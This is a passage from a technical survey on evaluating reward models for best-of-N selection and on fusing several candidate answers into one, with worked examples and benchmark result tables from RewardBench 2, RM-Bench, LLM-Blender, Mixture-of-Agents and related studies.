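Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time. Two reward models each score the right answer higher in 90% of the pairs that contain one right and one wrong answer. Model X makes its mistakes at the top of the ranking, where it puts a tenth of the wrong answers above all the correct ones. Model Y makes its mistakes at the bottom, where it puts a tenth of the correct answers below all the wrong ones. Otherwise both rank perfectly. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer this often:

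| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20.0% | 32.8% | 44.8% | 44.1% | 25.8% | 6.9% |
| Model Y | 20.0% | 32.8% | 54.8% | 79.6% | 95.8% | 99.8% |

With two candidates, the models do equally well because choosing between two answers is a pairwise comparison. In larger pools, a single overrated answer makes X fail, while Y needs only one correct answer that it scores highly.

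The same asymmetry holds for verifiers that only pass or fail an answer. By a formula in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), the accuracy of best-of-N approaches

p(1 − β) / ( p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α )

as N grows. Here p is the generator's success rate, α the share of wrong answers that the verifier passes, and β the share of correct answers that it fails. With p = 0.2, a verifier that passes 10% of wrong answers can't get beyond 71%, while one that fails 10% of correct answers approaches 100%.

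An ordinary accuracy test gives every pair the same weight, but *Whether or Where?* points out that best-of-64 takes roughly half of its winners from the top 1% of the generator's output. Those candidates are also close in quality and therefore hard to rank. In a theoretical analysis of reinforcement learning, *Chasing the Tail* found that a reward model can support nearly the best possible win rate even if it correctly orders only about the best 40% of answers.

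Pairwise accuracy is still informative. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, flipping a different share of the labels for each, and used each model in turn as the gold model for the other nine. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with reinforcement learning results, but models of similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results.

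One of their findings seems to contradict the argument about the top of the pool. The test pairs that best predicted best-of-N results set a middling answer against a poor one, while those that best predicted reinforcement learning results set a very good answer against a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because best-of-N optimizes less aggressively, which fits the example above, where the two models don't differ much until N reaches 8. Their gold and proxy models shared a base model and differed mainly in label noise, so a flaw common to all of them would not have counted as an error.

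### RewardBench 2

The first RewardBench, a widely used test from 2024, uses pairs of answers. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the reward model must pick the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. This format separates the two models in the example, since X would score 73% and Y 90%. *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, reports both kinds of accuracy and checks whether rankings stay the same across paraphrases.

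RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, in six domains:

| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Spot false statements, often deep inside an answer |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Check constraints such as "answer without the letter u" |
| Math | 183 | Find the correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | Prefer the appropriate refusal or the appropriate help |
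| Focus | 495 | Reject answers to a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | Score all valid answers above all invalid ones |

The Ties domain does not follow the one-in-four format. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. A model gets full marks only if the gap between its scores for right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among its scores for the right ones.

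Leading models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. These are some of the best results that Malik and colleagues list, all from models of 2025 or earlier:

| Judge | Average | Math | Instructions | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 |
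| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 76.5 | 69.9 | 41.9 | 74.1 | 90.3 | 96.4 | 86.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 |

Performance varies by task in ways the average score doesn't show. A scalar model with 8 billion parameters has the highest average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beats it by 12 points on math, and no model in the list handles precise instructions reliably.

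To test whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model selects answers, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers per prompt on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and general chat. The correlation between a model's average on RewardBench 2 and its average on these tasks was 0.87. The Factuality domain was the best single predictor, and the Math domain predicted results on mathematics and programming especially well. The correlation was weaker for IFEval, which tests instruction following, and PopQA, which tests factual recall, but results on these two tasks also correlated weakly with results on the others. The Focus and Ties domains predicted less, probably because none of the seven tasks directly requires those skills.

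A correlation of 0.87 is a good reason to avoid a model that scores 50, but not to prefer one that scores 84 to one that scores 82. The 113 models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, and a single generator wrote all the answers.

The benchmark is much less predictive of results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 different reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same performance. The reward model's base model and training prompts mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the generator or had been trained on different prompts than the reinforcement learning run used, even for reward models near the top of the ranking. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers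 to apply the recipe of a good reward model to their own base model.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always optimal for best-of-N, but can be a worse guide for reinforcement learning than a less accurate model. This is because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are.

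### When a benchmark stops working

A benchmark can lose its value as developers optimize for it. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested nine popular reward models, most of them strong on the first RewardBench. They used each one to tune a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by direct preference optimization. For every training prompt, the reward model picked the best of 16 answers as the "chosen" one. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing two anonymous models, then cast 12,190 votes on the tuned copies.

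Among these reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results. Four of the nine tuned copies ended slightly below the untuned model's rating of 1178, though within the margin of error. One of the four was tuned using NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model. The best copy reached 1216.

Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 across the 17 reward models in their training experiment, which seems to conflict with this. But they trained those models themselves, without tuning them to either benchmark. The two benchmarks agreed less across other developers' models, and Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had tuned to the original RewardBench. Nine models that all score well also have similar scores, so small distortions can reverse their order.

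Frick and colleagues built a replacement, Preference Proxy Evaluations. It contains 16,038 human votes on pairs of answers from 20 language models, along with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers and 32 responses each. *Whether or Where?* later used these pools of responses to study overoptimization. The benchmark's metrics reached a correlation of 0.77 with results on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy on the human votes predicted those results best, while the ability to put the 20 language models in the right overall order barely predicted them. A reward model's result in its weakest categories was more informative than its average, plausibly because a generator in training can exploit any weak spot.

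With only nine models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. And because the experiment measured training, it doesn't show that the first RewardBench had become useless for choosing a best-of-N judge.

### Matching the test to the task

Predictions improve when the benchmark resembles the task. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, compared with 0.24 for accuracy on code.

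CARB, a test of cultural awareness by Zhang and colleagues, predicted best-of-16 selection on other cultural tests far better than M-RewardBench, a translation of the first RewardBench. The comparison covered 20 reward models of varied quality, three multilingual tests and several generators. After reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation in results, compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench scores. GPT-4o graded the answers on two of the three tests, so these results partly depend on how it grades cultural appropriateness.

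Within-prompt accuracy is also the wrong measure for selecting the best training examples across many prompts. In one experiment in *Poolwise*, the reward model with the highest within-prompt accuracy selected a worse set than a model trained to get each prompt's average score right.

### Length, formatting, tone and agreement

Reward models often give higher scores to features that accompany quality but don't cause it. Suppose annotators prefer the longer answer in 70% of comparisons because longer answers usually contain more of what the user needs. A reward model that can't judge the content still reaches 70% accuracy if it scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Bradley–Terry training can't distinguish this shortcut from real judgement unless enough comparisons vary length and content separately.

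Formatting can become a shortcut in much the same way. Many comparisons set a strong language model against a weak one, and the strong one tends to use more headings and lists, so the reward model may learn to recognize its layout. A confident tone can be a sign of knowledge, and annotators who can't check a claim may rely on it. Agreeing with the user is often correct because users are often right. If annotators also like being agreed with, the agreeable answer will win even more of the comparisons. In a pool of candidates, these shortcuts favour answers that are padded, neatly formatted but wrong, or confidently made up, and answers that repeat the user's mistake.

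As a control, Frick and colleagues included a "reward model" that simply prefers the longer answer. It was right on 50% of pairs in mathematics but only 31% in programming, so preferring the longer program is worse than choosing at random. This may partly explain why all the declines that *Whether or Where?* found in these pools were in programming.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, measure style and substance separately. For most of the 1,327 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a right and a wrong answer, sometimes differing by a single word. It then produced each in three styles, which gives nine comparisons per prompt:

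| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right, detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right, detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the easy comparisons the right answer also has the more elaborate style, and in the hard ones the wrong answer does. The difference between the two shows how much style affects the verdict:

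| Judge | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the highest average of the nearly 40 judges tested. It does respond to content, since it is right three times out of four when the styles match, but an elaborate style raises its score about as much as being right does, which explains its 46.6% accuracy. On hard comparisons in mathematics it was right only 28.4% of the time. SOLAR has the opposite bias and does worse when the right answer is the elaborate one.

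In one example, a reward model scored explanations of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. It gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with how well generators performed after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench. Neither correlation is statistically significant, and both come from only four reward models. RM-Bench is therefore better for diagnosing style bias than for ranking reward models in general.

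### What causal-rubric training changed

Crome, a training method from Srivastava and colleagues, adds comparisons that ordinary data lack. Some are synthetic pairs that differ in one real quality, and others are pairs of answers to an unrelated question, labelled as ties. The researchers kept only the synthetic pairs that an ordinary reward model got wrong or was unsure about. They did not have to list the surface features in advance.

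The next table gives accuracy on the first RewardBench for pairwise models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds answers to unrelated questions.

| Category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Chat-Hard | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

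The gains are mostly in safety and reasoning. With other base models or scalar heads, Crome also averaged higher than RRM, but it scored up to 3.3 points lower on Chat-Hard and up to 2.2 points lower on Chat.

Srivastava and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the best-of-N selections of Crome and the ordinary reward model. With pools of four answers, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice for 28.1% of prompts and the ordinary model's for 13.9%. With pools of 32, the figures were 44.8% and 21.9%. Crome's lead grows with N only because ties become rarer. Leaving out ties, Crome won about 67% of the time at both pool sizes, so there is no sign that its choices hold up better as the pool grows.

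Much of the sensitivity to wording also remained. On reWordBench, which alters prompts and answers without changing their meaning, Crome's accuracy fell 19.8% from the original benchmark, and RRM's fell 21.5%.

### Testing a reward model on one's own task

Benchmarks can rule out weak reward models, but a developer can also measure directly how well a reward model selects answers. A reasonable start is 200 prompts from real use, with 32 answers to each from the generator that will be deployed. The reward model scores every answer. Tests, reference answers or people then determine which answers are good.

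One pool per prompt is enough for the whole curve of quality against N. After ranking M answers by score, best-of-N on a random subset of N of them returns the answer at rank k with probability

C(M − k, N − 1) / C(M, N),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a pool has eight answers, and those ranked second, third and fifth are correct. Best-of-N would then succeed this often:

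| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer returned | 37.5% | 50.0% | 44.3% | 0% |

Curves for single prompts are erratic, so the developer averages them over all prompts.

Labelling 12 answers from a pool of 32 is enough for a good estimate. The eight highest-scoring answers account for 93% of the selections at N = 8 and over 99% at N = 16, so one can label those eight and a random four of the other 24 to represent the rest. For essays, people can compare the winner of the full pool with the winner of four random answers from it, which takes at most one judgement per prompt.

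Reference curves on the same plot are useful for comparison. Oracle selection shows the ceiling, and always choosing the longest answer shows whether the reward model does more than measure length. Where answers can match, a majority vote is another useful reference. If the reward model's curve is far below the oracle's, a better reward model is needed. If it peaks and then falls, a smaller pool or one of the more cautious selection rules would help.

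With 200 prompts, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small peak may be due to chance. The developer should choose N on half of the prompts and check it on the other half. *Whether or Where?* automates this for pools of 32. If the four top-scoring answers in one half of the data are worse on average than the whole pool, it caps N at the value that worked best on that half and tests the cap on the other half. This warning sign and ordinary rank accuracy were about equally good at predicting where a cap would help. M should be at least as large as any N the developer might use.

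When no labels are available, Yano and colleagues suggest fitting two overlapping normal distributions to the scores in a pool and assuming that the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. From the fitted means and spreads, a developer can estimate the pool size at which the top-scoring wrong answer catches up with the top-scoring correct one, and keep the pool smaller than that. The method requires little computation, but its assumption may fail when a reward model gives higher scores to polished mistakes.

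A developer can run a small test for surface features by editing answers and recording how far the score moves. Zhang and colleagues did this with 100 examples each in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, changing either an answer's cultural content or only its wording, its language or an explicit mention of the culture. The best judges' scores changed mostly with the content, and the weaker judges' scores mostly with the surface features. For another task, a developer could add a factual error to some answers and headings or a more confident tone to others. The developer needs to repeat both tests whenever the generator or the kind of prompt changes, since a reward model can lose accuracy on unfamiliar material.

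## How do reward scores enter a fused answer?

Fusion takes a prompt x and some or all of the candidates y₁, …, y_N, and produces a new answer

y = F(x, S), where S is a subset of {y₁, …, y_N}.

F is the fusor, usually a language model that reads the prompt and the candidates as one long input. Selection is the special case in which the answer y must be one of the candidates.

This definition doesn't require a score, but a developer can use scores to choose S, to order or weight the candidates, to tell the fusor which ones to rely on, to train the fusor, or to decide whether to return y.

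### What a score does to three partly right answers

Suppose a user asks why we always see the same side of the Moon, and how much of its surface is visible from Earth.

| Candidate | Right | Wrong or missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The Moon turns once per orbit because Earth's gravity slowed its spin | Says that we only ever see exactly half | 1.1 |
| B | The Moon turns once per orbit, and small wobbles bring about 59% of it into view over time | Gives no cause | 0.8 |
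| C | Small wobbles bring about 59% of it into view over time | Says that the Moon doesn't turn at all | −0.7 |

A filter that passes on the top two candidates removes C, including its claim that the Moon doesn't turn. The fusor can then take the cause from A and the 59% from B, but it still has to detect that A and B disagree about the visible share. The scores don't help with this because they rate whole answers, not the parts the fusor must choose between, and A scores higher than B despite being wrong on this point.

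Now suppose C is long and neatly formatted, and the reward model gives it 1.6. The filter keeps C and A and drops B. If the fusor's input includes the scores, C's higher score might lead it to favor C and write that Earth's gravity slowed the Moon until it stopped turning, a claim neither candidate made. Fusion isn't necessarily worse than selection here, since best-of-N would have returned C unchanged, while the fusor might catch C's mistake by comparing it with A.

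### Filtering the pool: LLM-Blender

Jiang and colleagues' LLM-Blender, built around PairRanker, was the first system to rank and then fuse the answers of instruction-following models. It used eleven open models because none was best at everything. Vicuna wrote the best answer most often, but for only 21% of the instructions.

All eleven models answer the instruction, and the 400-million-parameter PairRanker ranks the answers. The fusor, a 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, then takes the instruction and the top three answers and generates a new one. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it to produce a reference answer from these inputs. Flan-T5 was also one of the eleven generators, and it ranked lowest.

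To evaluate the system, ChatGPT compared the answers to each of 5,000 test instructions in pairs and ranked them by number of wins. A lower average rank is better.

| Answer returned | Average rank | At least as good as Vicuna's | At least as good as Open Assistant's | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidate | 6.14 | 37.8% | 36.9% | 29.1% |
| Open Assistant, the best single model | 3.90 | 62.8% | – | 52.0% |
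| PairRanker's first choice | 3.20 | 54.8% | 57.8% | 65.1% |
| Fused answer | 3.01 | 70.7% | 77.7% | 68.6% |

Selection accounted for most of the gain in average rank, improving on the best single model by 0.70, while fusion added 0.19. Fusion looks more valuable in direct comparisons with the two strongest models, where it added 16 and 20 percentage points. The average rank may also understate fusion's contribution, because a fused answer is ranked against all eleven candidates, while a selected one is ranked against only the other ten.

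Some of fusion's gain may come from style. GPT-4 or ChatGPT wrote about 93% of the reference answers in the dataset. The fusor was trained to imitate these references, and ChatGPT had access to them when it judged the answers. The fused answers averaged 79.1 on BERTScore, which measures similarity to the reference, while always picking the candidate closest to the reference would have given 77.7. Fusion therefore scored higher on this measure than selecting among the candidates could, but the fusor could have achieved this by combining content or by writing more like ChatGPT.

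Training coverage was also unusually good, because PairRanker had learned from 100,000 instructions of the same kinds, answered by the same eleven models.

A filter can use agreement between answers instead of a reward model. In *SCE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) drew 15 answers to each question from three models. They used GPT-3.5 to count how many of the other answers agreed in meaning with each one, then fused the answers with the most agreement. This method needs no comparison data, but like majority voting, it can discard a correct answer that few candidates share.

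### Ordering and weighting the candidates

In machine translation, scores can guide each step of fusion. The QE-fusion algorithm in *Don't Rank, Combine! Combining Machine Translation Hypotheses Using Quality Estimation* (2024) starts from the highest-scored translation and finds the places where other candidates differ from it. At each place in turn, it tries every alternative wording, scores the resulting sentences with a learned quality model, and keeps the best few versions.

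If the algorithm keeps the versions from earlier steps as candidates, the final translation can't score lower than the best original candidate. But this method also searches a much larger space than best-of-N. With four wordings at each of five places, there are 1,024 possible translations, although the algorithm scores only some of them. At each step, it may choose a wording that the quality model overrates, so the risk of overoptimization grows with the number of places as well as the number of candidates.

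Weights are harder to apply to text than to votes, because there is no obvious way to include 70% of one paragraph and 30% of another. *MiniRep* (2026) weights the participants in a debate between language models by the estimated quality and risk of their proposals. It can flag up to about 30% of them as suspect, for example because a proposal falsely claims that the others agree with it. For a fusor that writes free text, the simplest substitute for a weight is to put the score in its prompt.

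### Layered designs and scores in the prompt

Mixture-of-Agents, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, applies fusion several times. In the default version, six open models answer the prompt. Each of the six then reads all six answers and writes a new one, and Qwen1.5-110B-Chat writes the final answer from those. If A(i, j) is model j in layer i, the input to the next layer is

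x(i+1) = x(1) + [instruction to synthesize] + A(i, 1)(x(i)) + … + A(i, n)(x(i)),

where x(1) is the user's prompt and + joins texts.

Mixture-of-Agents gives the fusing model the candidate answers without scores and warns it that some may be biased or incorrect. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 judge compares answers with those of an earlier GPT-4 model, was 65.1%, against 57.5% for GPT-4o. Results were much worse when Qwen1.5-110B picked one of the candidates instead of writing its own answer. The fused answers overlapped more with the candidates that the judge preferred, so the fusing model seems to do some selection without a reward model. FusioN, a later method, also fuses answers without one.

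The experiments also suggest that a weaker model's answers can be more useful to fuse than a stronger model's. Alone, Llama 3 70B had a win rate of 34.4% and Qwen1.5-110B had 43.9%. But when Qwen1.5-110B fused six answers from a single model, its win rate was 60.6% with Llama's answers and 56.7% with its own. A filter that keeps the highest-scored candidates could therefore discard those that would most improve the fused answer. Fusing answers from all six models gave 61.3%, so variety helped too.

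Extra layers give mistakes more chances to spread. Suppose one of three answers contains a false claim, and each of the three models in the next layer independently copies it 30% of the time. At least one model repeats it 66% of the time, and at least two do 22% of the time. The following layer could easily treat repetition by two models as agreement.

*ReM-MoA* (Ping, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how accuracy changes with the number of layers, using three models per layer, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks in mathematics, logic, code, general knowledge and common sense.

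| System | 1 layer | 3 layers | 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Mixture-of-Agents | 59.6% | 62.7% | 55.6% |
| RMoA | 60.7% | 65.0% | 65.2% |
| ReM-MoA | 62.4% | 68.9% | 74.0% |
| ReM-MoA with a trained reviewer | 62.7% | 70.2% | 76.3% |

The plain design did worse with nine layers than with one. RMoA prevented this decline by passing on a varied subset of the answers along with what changed since the previous layer, but layers after the third added almost nothing. The prompts in *RMoA* (2025) include another kind of filter, in which a language model picks a fixed number of responses for their correctness, fluency, relevance and quality, and also decides whether to stop early.

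In ReM-MoA, a reviewer reads the three solutions from each layer side by side and gives each one a whole-number score and a short reason. The system stores the solutions with their scores and reasons. In the next layer, one model's prompt includes the best and worst solutions so far, another's includes the two best, and the third's includes the two worst, all with their scores and reasons. Bad solutions thus serve as examples of what to avoid, whereas an ordinary filter would discard them. The final fusor also uses this store.

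With nine layers, average accuracy fell by 4.3 points when the models received only the previous layer's solutions, by 2.5 when all three received the same solutions, and by 1.5 when the reasons were removed. None of these tests removed the scores alone, so it is unclear whether the fusors use the scores themselves or whether the benefit comes from selecting which solutions they receive. The reviewer adds one model call per layer, bringing the total to 37 for nine layers.

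The untrained reviewer was an ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. To train it, Ping and colleagues ran the system on 500 problems and had GPT-5.5 score and comment on the solutions from each layer, so the reviewer learned from the kind of solutions it would later judge. In a separate test on the five training subjects, the trained reviewer raised accuracy at nine layers by 1.9 points on average. The gain was 0.8 points when the subject being tested was missing from its training data.

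### Training the fusor on correct answers

Small models often fuse answers poorly without training for the task. When Llama 3 8B fused seven generators' answers to GSM8K problems without such training, average accuracy fell from 85.9% to 84.1%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fixed this in *CoT-based Synthesizer* by training the same model on examples of successful fusion.

The researchers first had Llama 3 8B write candidates for problems with known answers. The larger Llama 3.1 70B then analysed the candidates and wrote a new solution, with up to 50 attempts per problem. If all the candidates were wrong, the researchers told the larger model so and asked it to learn from the errors. For mathematics, they kept only solutions that matched the known answer. For questions about tables, where correct answers can be worded in many ways, they used a learned critic to score the solutions and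 kept the high-scoring ones. This turned 12,000 mathematics problems into 295,000 training examples, and 18,000 table questions into 87,000.

The resulting fusor takes five candidates as input and generates a discussion of them, followed by its answer. The next table shows its accuracy averaged over the seven generators. WikiTQ consists of questions about tables.

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | WikiTQ |
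|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 55.2% | 85.9% | 78.9% |
| Majority vote | 60.8% | 88.4% | – |
| Best-of-5 with ArmoRM | 60.0% | 88.8% | 81.8% |
| Best-of-5 with a task-specific reward model | 59.7% | 88.4% | 81.7% |
| Untrained 8B fusor | 57.5% | 84.1% | – |
| Trained 8B fusor | 62.6% | 89.3% | 83.6% |
| Untrained 70B fusor | 63.4% | 89.8% | 85.8% |

After training, the small 8B fusor performed nearly as well as the large model that wrote its training examples. The written analysis of the candidates in those examples mattered, because the 8B model reached only 57.7% on MATH-500 when the researchers trained it on the large model's direct solutions instead.

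With Llama 3 8B as the generator, the trained fusor solved 188 of the 500 MATH-500 problems, against 171 for the better of the two reward models. In nine of the 17 extra problems, all five candidates were wrong, and in the other eight, three were correct. When only one candidate was correct, the reward model found the right answer slightly more often than the fusor did, on 36 problems against 33. The fusor may have solved some of the nine problems with no correct candidate by itself, so they don't prove that it combined sound steps from bad solutions.

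Reinforcement learning removes the need for example solutions. Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a fusor with 1.7 billion parameters on sets of eight solutions to competition problems. The fusor received a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Most sets were easy, meaning that a majority vote already gave the right answer, so the researchers kept every hard set and added half as many easy ones. On AIME 2025, the fusor trained on this mixture scored 50.0%, compared with 46.1% when trained on hard sets alone, 46.7% when trained on all the data, and 44.9% without training.

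A majority vote scored 45.9% on the same solutions, and best-of-8 scored about 40% with either a 7-billion or a 72-billion-parameter reward model. Which baseline scores higher depends on the generator. When the same generator ran without its long reasoning mode, the larger reward model scored 26.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 18.1% for the majority vote and 30.0% for the trained fusor.

### Training the generator and the fusor together

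If a fusor is trained on a fixed generator's answers and the generator later changes, the fusor's training data no longer fully covers the answers it receives. Training only the generator is not reliable either. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers can leave a model worse at fusing than it was before.

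ParaGator (Aggarwal et al., March 2026) simultaneously trains one model to write a pool of candidates and to write a fused answer after reading all of them. No reward model filters or ranks the pool. The fused answer earns a reward if it is correct, while the candidates share a reward for pool coverage, so the model benefits from trying different approaches.

To assign this shared reward, the method gives every possible group of k candidates a reward of 1 if it contains a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A candidate's credit is the average reward of the groups that include it, minus the average over all groups. Suppose the model writes eight candidates, one of them correct, and k is 4. Every group that includes the correct answer gets a reward of 1, and half of all groups include it, so its credit is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A group that includes a given wrong answer also contains the correct one with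 probability 3/7, so the wrong answer's credit is 0.43 − 0.5 = −0.07. If five of the eight are correct, every group of four contains a correct answer and all the credits are zero. As with Ousherovitch and Tewari's objective, training therefore concentrates on problems that the pool doesn't yet cover reliably.

In the main experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 10,000 mathematics problems. They also repeated the fusion step, using the fused answers as the next pool of candidates. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of competition problems.

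| What the training rewards | Single candidate | After one fusion | After three fusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 15.5% | 14.3% | 11.5% |
| Correct candidates | 24.9% | 26.5% | 28.1% |
| Correct fused answers, with fixed candidates | 19.7% | 25.5% | 31.5% |
| Correct candidates and fused answers | 24.9% | 26.7% | 27.5% |
| Pool coverage and correct fused answers (ParaGator) | 26.2% | 30.3% | 34.0% |

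The coverage reward seems to account for the improvement, since training both roles with ordinary rewards did no better after three fusions than training on candidates alone. The advantage is less consistent for a model already trained extensively. Starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct and training on scientific problems, ParaGator reached 61.4% on competition mathematics after fusion, compared with 58.9% for ordinary rewards in both roles. On scientific problems, ordinary rewards scored slightly higher, at 58.7% compared with 58.1%.

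Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a fusor can't produce a correct solution from incorrect ones, because in their tests with two untrained models the accuracy of repeated fusion never exceeded the pool coverage of four initial answers. But average accuracy can stay below pool coverage even if the fusor solves a few problems that no candidate did, so their result is compatible with the nine problems that the CoT-based Synthesizer solved. The limit also doesn't hold throughout their own results. The model trained only on fused answers ended up above its initial pool coverage on all four sets of problems. On the HMMT competition, for example, it reached 17.0%, compared with initial coverage of 9.0%. That model had practised solving problems only with candidates in view, so it was probably better at solving them as a fusor than as a generator.

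All the reinforcement learning rewards in these experiments come from checking final answers, not from a learned reward model. For essays or advice, a developer would usually have to reward the fusor with a proxy score, which it could overoptimize.

### Checking the fused answer before returning it

A developer can also score the fused answer and return the best original candidate instead if the candidate scores higher. This simple safeguard is best-of-N with the fused answer added to the pool, and it requires only one more call to a scalar reward model. Clear published examples that use a separate reward model are hard to find.

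*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that solves visual puzzles by generating up to 29 candidates through text, images and code. Three copies of a prompted language model then read all the candidates with their reasoning. Each copy names a first and second choice, and may propose a synthesis instead of an existing answer. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the system returns the two answers with the most points, since the benchmark allows two guesses. On the public puzzles, this judging solved seven more than a majority vote did and accounted for 13% of the total cost. A synthesized answer competes with the originals for points, but the judge that wrote it also votes for it, so the check is not independent.

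Whether such a check helps depends on how good the fusor already is. Suppose the fused answer is better than the best candidate for 60% of prompts, and the reward model identifies the better of the two 75% of the time, whichever it is. Checking then returns the better answer for 75% of prompts instead of 60%. If the fusor improves until its answer is better for 85% of prompts, the same check lowers that share to 75%. (The size of the differences matters too, because a check that catches only disasters could be worthwhile even with a strong fusor.)

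A reward model biased towards length would also approve fused answers too often, because they collect points from several candidates and can easily become longer. Wang and colleagues found that their system's answers were slightly wordier than a single model's. Before relying on the check, a developer should test it on pairs where the fused answer is longer but worse.

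## When does a fused answer beat the best candidate?

Suppose a good answer has to make six separate points, and each candidate has a 60% chance of getting any one point right. If these chances are independent, a single candidate gets 3.6 points right on average, and the best of five gets 4.9. Each point has a 99% chance of being right in at least one of the five, so a fusor that always recognized the right version would average 5.9. Selecting a single candidate can't reach that average because the correct points are spread across several candidates.

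How much fusion can add depends on how many points the answer has to make:

| Points in the answer | Right in one candidate | Right in the best of five | Right in at least one of five | Share of those a fusor must keep to match the best of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 6 | 60% | 82% | 99% | 83% |
| 30 | 60% | 70% | 99% | 71% |

If the answer is a single number, fusion can at best tie with a perfect selector. In a report with 30 points, fusion can lose more than a quarter of the available material and still tie with one. Fusion has less of an advantage in real pools, because candidates often make the same mistakes and some are consistently better than others. But real selectors are imperfect, which makes them easier to beat.

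Fusion can make an answer worse by combining parts that work separately but not together. For example, one candidate recipe might bake a loaf at 220 °C for 30 minutes and another at 180 °C for 50 minutes. Either works, but a fused recipe that uses the first temperature and the second time burns the bread. Best-of-N can choose a bad candidate, but it can't introduce a new mistake because it returns the candidate unchanged. A fusor can also drop a correct answer in favour of a wrong one that more candidates share.

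### Five samples and one prompted fusor

The broadest direct comparison is *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D'souza and colleagues, 2025), from Cohere's research lab, which was presented at ICLR 2026. The study gave the same candidates to a reward model, which selects one, and to a fusor, which combines them using a method called Fusion-of-N, or FusioN.

The fusor was Command A, a 111-billion-parameter Cohere model with no special training for the task. It was given the candidates without scores and prompted to compare their strengths and weaknesses, then write an answer that combined the best parts and avoided the weak ones. The competing method used a strong in-house reward model, which averaged 76.1 on RewardBench 2 and led the openly tested models on a multilingual version of the first RewardBench.

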